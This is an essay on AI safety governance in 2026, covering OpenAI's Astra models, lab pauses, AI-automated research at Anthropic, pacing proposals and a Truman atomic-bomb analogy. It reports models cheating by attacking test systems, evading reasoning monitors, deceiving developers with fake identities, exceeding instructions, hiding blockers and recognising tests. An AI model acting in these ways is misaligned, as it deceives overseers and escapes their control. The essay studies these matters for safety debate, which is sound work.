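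Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill would require companies to report an incident only if it happened outside structured testing. That requirement would probably not have applied to the incident the sponsors cited.

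### Astra goes from a warning to a release

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

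OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

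It is unclear whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. Read literally, the rule required OpenAI to halt Astra's development until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard, but some training and testing of Astra was still under way on 18 August. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the necessary controls by then and that the remaining work met them. Outsiders could not check this because the April 2025 framework had left the Critical standard to be written later, so OpenAI was setting the standard while deciding whether its own work met it.

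By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 28 August OpenAI had restarted the large training run, which was for later versions of Astra. It released Astra itself, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

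OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this big improvement, refusals alone would not have been enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

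OpenAI also built a test around the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But the company's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Astra's result is less reassuring as a consequence, because those monitors detect bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

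On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both findings can be correct, since the tests differed, but a company that relies mainly on its own tests would have seen only the favourable one.

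### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its alignment tests

On the day the British report came out, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. Both faults matter more when people leave a model to work alone.

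The High and Critical thresholds are based on what a model can do, and they don't cover deception or overstepping instructions. The framework deals with such behaviour indirectly. If a model is already High or Critical in some area, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to undermine them. By September the company had also added alignment tests that a model has to pass before internal use. OpenAI's rules probably gave leadership a sound basis for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody could have predicted the decision from the published thresholds.

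In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. He notes that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and that it apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI stays careful, its rivals have strong reasons to release whatever they have. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. OpenAI has itself called for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. In 2026, however, the one government with effective power over these companies used an unpublished voluntary framework.

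OpenAI said it would continue to build on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked on the faults. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

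A pass is weaker evidence of safety when developers have spent weeks fixing the faults that the same tests exposed. In an invented example, 30 per cent of candidate models are unsafe, and the tests fail 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the safe ones. About 9 per cent of the models that pass are then unsafe. If developers train against the known faults and the tests then catch only 40 per cent of unsafe models, that share rises to 22 per cent. Any company that repairs a model and tests it again faces this problem. New tests help, and so do outside testers whose methods the developers have not trained against. On 16 November, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate its models and safeguards from within.

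### A threshold, an incident or pressure from staff

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main reason OpenAI gave | Did its thresholds require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Pause some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident | Not explicitly |
| 7 August | Stop work on Astra that falls short of new security rules | It could not rule out the Critical level | Yes, and arguably they required more |
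| Until 28 August | Hold back the largest training run | The incident, the finding on Astra and fast internal progress | Partly |
| 3 September | Release Astra with limits | The safeguards reduced the risk enough | They required safeguards but left their strength to judgement |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment results | Only indirectly |

The written threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before it had a model that might reach it, so in August staff could argue about test results rather than about what should count as dangerous. The threshold also attached consequences to the finding. Without it, a very high score on a hacking test might have looked like good news for the product.

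The incident seems to have mattered more than the finding on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the incident, about two weeks before it reached any conclusion about Astra. It also raised its alignment standards in response, and Astra later failed to meet the company's standards. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies. Perhaps the finding on Astra would have led to stricter rules anyway, but OpenAI had been free to write those rules since 2023 and wrote many of them only after its agents got out.

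It is harder to tell how much staff influenced the decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several people who left before the August pause, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led work on the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. That is plausible, but he was an outsider, and OpenAI's posts do not mention it.

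The law probably had the least direct influence. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit with that law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework can go beyond legal requirements, and it cited no legal duty when it paused. However, it had recently seen the government act against a company whose safeguards officials distrusted.

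By November many of the emergency measures had become routine. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI set out its safeguards from training to public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

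### What caution cost and what it might have earned

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gave them reasons to look careful and reasons to hurry. Some people suspected that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra to excite investors, since a model too dangerous to sell would seem powerful. Jackson doubts this because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The cancellation also came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

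Still, OpenAI could manage without the cancelled version. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it had a replacement by mid-November. Holding back a model when customers already have a good one is much easier than holding back the only product that can keep up with a rival. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra also prevented some businesses and public agencies from using it to repair their own systems.

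Anthropic, which judged in August that it did not need to pause, was loosening some safeguards at the time. On the day OpenAI called Astra Critical, Anthropic announced new versions of Fable and Mythos that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often and, for some users, cybersecurity questions about 60 per cent less often. Axios saw this as a commercially friendly move shortly before a share offering, and customers had complained about refusals. But a filter that blocks fewer harmless questions is better if it still blocks the harmful ones, and the percentages do not show whether it does. Some of Anthropic's investors had also wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, so his public warnings were not an obvious way to please shareholders.

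### Staff who left and staff who stayed

The pauses did not reassure everyone at the companies. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic as head of alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk.

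By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, which outsiders rely on for most of what they know about its models. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

In an essay published on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to leave. Saunders had similarly concluded that leaving is the safest default for people who can no longer uphold their principles. His account also shows a drawback of leaving, since many or all of his allies from 2023 had left OpenAI long before it had a Critical model to release. In September, Paul Christiano instead joined the board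 of OpenAI's nonprofit, despite his doubts about the company. Staff can influence managers by threatening to resign only while they still work there, and the threat carries little weight if they would never leave.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The word "many" is imprecise, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter, but employees who expect to sell shares soon have a reason to keep quiet.

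OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Six days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since one of the models involved had never been released.

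## AI companies hand their own research to AI models

AI companies also use their strongest internal models to build the next ones. Nobody has to approve this as a whole. For example, an engineer lets Claude fix a bug, and a few months later the team lets it run experiments overnight. Each choice is easy to reverse, but thousands of them together may matter more than any single release. They lead towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help.

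### How much of the work Claude does

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research Claude leads. Between August and October, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

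| What they measured | Result | How they got it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged into production | Over 80% by Claude in May 2026 | Anthropic traces lines to their author | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | A count of lines | Quality |
| Staff output with AI | About 4 times as much, in March 2026 | Median guess of 130 research staff | People's tendency to overrate their own gains |
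| Research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Claude models rate tasks | An independent check on the ratings |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | About twice the earlier pace | METR compares test results over time | Messy tasks with no clear answer |

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what would follow if each useful line of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and experimenting. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and then became instant, the engineer could only double their output. For output to rise eightfold, coding would have had to take seven-eighths of the time. So a good part of the extra code is probably work that people would once have skipped. Anthropic gives the example of a batch of more than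 800 fixes in April, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26 per cent figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it.

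Both the investigator and the judge were therefore Claude models. The records may also miss research that leaves little trace, such as a conversation in which two people abandon an idea. Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI models at choosing which problems matter, and a month of good choices might fill very few entries in a work log. The rise from February to August is more informative than either number, if the ratings were equally generous in both months.

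METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at results rather than tasks. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

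It is hard to estimate how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic had estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the boost it observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guessed that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. METR's later finding fits Redwood's guess better.

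OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released less information that can be compared. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its staff had used early versions of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to debug that model's own training. Sam Altman has set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by 2028. At Google DeepMind, a coding agent called AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated researcher was a few years away. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risks from agents they use internally, so Anthropic is not the only company relying on such agents.

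### Model 2

On 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, Anthropic published its latest *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed a model called only "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell.

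A public release gives many people a chance to object. The launch date sets a deadline for testing, outside evaluators often get access, and customers complain if something is wrong. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within a weekend, for example. Model 2 had no launch date or customers, and the staff best placed to notice its faults were the people whose work it was speeding up. The public learned of Model 2 from the report, which came out a month after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered.

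Anthropic reviews a model before staff use it widely, and an automated system can block an agent's action before it happens. In August that system examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads conversations afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. People look at the 50 or so that seem most serious, and AI models do the rest of the checking.

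Anthropic argued in the *Risk Report* that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. If that is right, outsiders see the least of the more dangerous kind of deployment.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it did not need to pause, and it continued development at the same pace. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber incidents. It also said it was less confident about Model 2's abilities than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

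METR published its opinion of that risk estimate in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

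This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, so the criticism is probably what the reviewers believed. Their reason for agreeing is uncomfortable. If Anthropic is safe mainly because its models are limited, then every success in its research makes it less safe, and Model 2 was meant to speed up that research.

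### The point at which someone has to decide

Company safety frameworks are supposed to interrupt this gradual handover by setting a level of automation that requires a formal decision. OpenAI's framework sets its Critical level at full automation of AI research or a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months. Google DeepMind has a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments.

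Anthropic's experience suggests that such thresholds are hard to apply. In its February 2026 risk report, the company assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had already become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) noted this reliance and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions. METR published this finding on 8 May, ten weeks after Anthropic's staff had started using an early version of the much stronger Mythos Preview.

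By August Anthropic had changed the threshold, and the argument depended on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

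METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the view of METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". METR's own estimate for October ran from 1.1 to 2.9, a range too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic treated the threshold as not crossed despite this uncertainty. It could have assumed the opposite until it could show otherwise, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability.

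Crossing the line would also have had milder consequences than under Anthropic's original policy. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the February 2026 version, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It makes separate recommendations for the whole industry.

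Anthropic defends the change with an argument about rivals. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. The argument has some merit, and a promise that managers would break under pressure is worth little. But the new wording lets the people who would lose out by stopping judge whether both conditions are met. One analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic was essentially in the lead. If so, the decision to continue depended on a risk rating that METR thought might not reflect a real increase in risk.

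### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws to address internal deployment directly. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see the summaries, and no official has to approve a model before staff use it.

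The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If his figures count every stage of training, as the law does, its duties on internal use may not apply to some of the strongest models in the world. Anthropic reports on these models anyway, but another company might not.

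The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, but its rules focus on products. An explanatory passage in the AI Act exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to something it provides to others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes training data for next year's Claude is essential to a product. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires them to assess risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. They also agree to describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models, but this description is due when they put the model on the market, which may never happen for Model 2.

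### Stumbling into a catastrophe

Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes how a disaster could happen without anybody choosing it. Karnofsky was then helping to run the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In his scenario, early AI systems misbehave visibly, and developers train the bad behaviour out of them. This might teach a system to behave well, or only to behave well when somebody could catch it, and the two look the same in testing. Companies see the problems disappear, customers are pleased, and anyone who holds back falls behind competitors. People hand over more and more work, including AI research, until the systems are capable of taking control.

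Each step in this story seems reasonable given the last one, a pattern that sociologists who study accidents call the normalisation of deviance. The story depends on the unproven assumption that training produces systems with hidden aims of their own, and without that assumption the same events describe a successful industry.

The usual reply is that gradual change leaves time to correct mistakes. Faults should show up while they are still small, and a company can take work back from a model that handles it badly. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Human review also still slows the process. Anthropic found that it became the new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

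Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that hasn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast at 26 per cent, 2 times at 50 per cent, 5 times at 80 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent. A steady rise in automation could therefore produce little change for a while and then a great deal. The formula is crude, since experiments take computing time however fast the researcher is, and it ignores the help Claude gives with tasks that it doesn't lead.

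Correction also takes time. Anthropic's August report covered the models in use on 15 July, and METR published its doubts about the threshold on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. Much of the checking also depends on the models themselves. Claude reviews proposed code, rates how much of the research it leads, and contributed a review of the risk assessment to the *Risk Report*. A flaw common to several versions of Claude could get past all three checks.

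Taking the work back from the models may also become harder. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic could still switch Model 2 off in an afternoon, but it would then need people who understood what Model 2 had built.

### Proposals to set the pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI systems' abilities would outrun anyone's capacity to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Euronews' headline, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026),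 slightly overstated their request.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They have the authority to slow their own companies, and their signatures show that they recognise the stakes. They feel trapped by competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the petition that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This may well be true, but it is also a convenient belief for anyone who would rather not stop. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

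The hard part of a slowdown is verifying that everyone complies. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheats could take the lead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) notes that China dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic".

In November Pachocki proposed a measure that companies could adopt one by one. When a model first learns from text, it predicts each next piece of the text, and its "loss" is its average error:

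*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of pieces and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

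Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He finds loss useful in research because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. By definition, loss describes a model before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with equal loss could differ a great deal in how much AI research they can do. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and for that purpose reinforcement learning matters at least as much as the training before it.

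*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting how companies use their chips. In its example, a company that spends 66 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable would cut this to 20 per cent and use about half for serving customers. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. The rule would apply to a model like Model 2 because it covers research whether or not the company releases the result.

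Amodei wants a law, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles, which include evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit requires a way to measure speed, and the dispute over the 1.97 figure shows how imprecise the current measure is. Kaplan's figures give some support to Dean and Larsen's approach. He wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent improvement in models' capabilities, so a cap on the size of a training run would miss much of the progress. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company cannot test new algorithms without it.

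## Does knowing the stakes change what people decide? Evidence from 1945, exercises and experiments

Most of the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* presumably still build more capable models. So recognising the stakes doesn't guarantee a different decision, but it may make one more likely. The history of the atomic bomb, which people in AI often look to for guidance, is a useful case because President Truman's understanding of the weapon seems to have changed within about two weeks, and dated documents record much of the change.

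### What Truman understood before Hiroshima

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945. Thirteen days later the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave him his first full briefing on the bomb. Groves brought a 23-page report, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein's online collection of documents cited in his book *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Groves later recalled Truman complaining, "I don't like to read papers."

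Truman did grasp that the weapon was enormously powerful. At the Potsdam conference in July, he heard Groves's account of the first test, which had released energy equal to at least 15,000 tons of TNT. He told Stimson that the account gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence".

Truman may have badly misunderstood the target, however. Kyoto had been the planners' first choice, but Stimson wanted to spare it, arguing that its destruction could leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union. Truman agreed on 24 July. The next day he wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Hiroshima had an army headquarters, but it was a city full of civilians, and according to Kuznick the planners aimed at the civilian part.

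Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, thinks the journal records an honest mistake, in which Truman took Stimson's contrast between a civilian city and a military one to be far sharper than it was. Wellerstein also doubts that Truman expected two attacks in quick succession. On 24 July, Stimson showed Truman a telegram saying that the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready around 6 August and the second around 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, so Truman could easily have expected a single attack followed by a pause of more than two weeks.

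Groves drafted the strike order of 25 July, and Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. Under the order, the air force was to drop further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff", according to Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*. In an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein said he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman was shown the order. Truman had the formal authority, but on this account the people who had planned the attack for months decided nearly everything except whether to bomb Kyoto.

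Historians disagree about how large a part Truman played in the decision to use the bomb. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) presents their interpretations alongside the documents. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made "a real decision" among several forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls his choice a decision not to override existing plans. Bernstein and Richard Frank allow that Truman may have deceived himself about the target. If he did, a clearer briefing might not have helped, because he might have avoided taking it in.

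In *Can It Have Been Right?*, Gewen reviews Wilson Miscamble's defence of Truman, which argues that there was no viable alternative to dropping the bombs. If Miscamble is right, a perfectly informed president would have made the same decision.

### The petition that stayed in a file

Some of the scientists tried to tell Truman what was at stake. In June 1945 a group at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. The group warned that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the world learned that the weapon existed. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the proposal, writing, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

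On 17 July, Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and 69 colleagues made a more moderate request in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its detailed terms for Japan and Japan had refused them, and then to decide himself whether to use it, in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

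According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw the petition. Groves had insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who sent it through Kenneth Nichols to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. (Saunders writes that the petition went to the politician James Byrnes, but in the museum's account Byrnes refused an earlier memorandum that spring.) Few of the signatories were able to go on working on weapons after the war.

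Secrecy also kept the number of signatures down, since many people on the project did not know they were building a bomb. At Los Alamos, where staff did know, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition by arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure.

Even if Truman had read the petition, its main request might not have changed his mind, because it overlapped with advice he had already received. In June, Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, urged him to make clear that Japan could keep its emperor, and warned that silence would lead to many deaths. The final demand for surrender did not include that assurance. The petition's other request might have had more effect, because it asked Truman to make a decision that his subordinates were treating as already made.

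### What changed on 10 August

The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people immediately, and Stimson briefed Truman on the destruction on 8 August. The next day a second bomb killed at least 39,000 in Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would be ready to drop in the first good weather after the 17th. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it over Japan "without express authority from the President".

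That afternoon, Truman told his cabinet he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

This is the best evidence from 1945 that understanding the stakes changed a decision. Truman had the same office and powers as in July, but he had since learned who was dying. However, Japan's first offer of surrender also reached Washington that day, so it looked as though he had much less to lose by pausing than he would have had a week earlier.

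Four days later, on 14 August, with no surrender yet announced, Truman told British officials "sadly" that he had "no alternative but to order an atomic bomb to be dropped on Tokyo". Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) reproduces this account and adds that he may not have known that no bomb would be available for another week. The surrender arrived within hours. Truman had taken control of the weapon and become reluctant to use it, but his remark suggests that he had not ruled it out.

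In December, Truman still thought the first two atomic attacks had been right. He wrote in notes for a speech that a quarter of a million young Americans were worth "a couple of Japanese cities". By then he had a decision to defend, and his figure was about eight times the casualty estimate that Marshall had given in June.

The lasting effect was on who controlled the bomb. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) describes how Truman resisted the generals' demands for custody of the weapons until the Korean War. Even when he gave them a small number, he alone could order their use, and he never did. Horror at what the bomb did to people seems to have made him more reluctant to use it, but he still authorised the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

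### Where the comparison with AI fails

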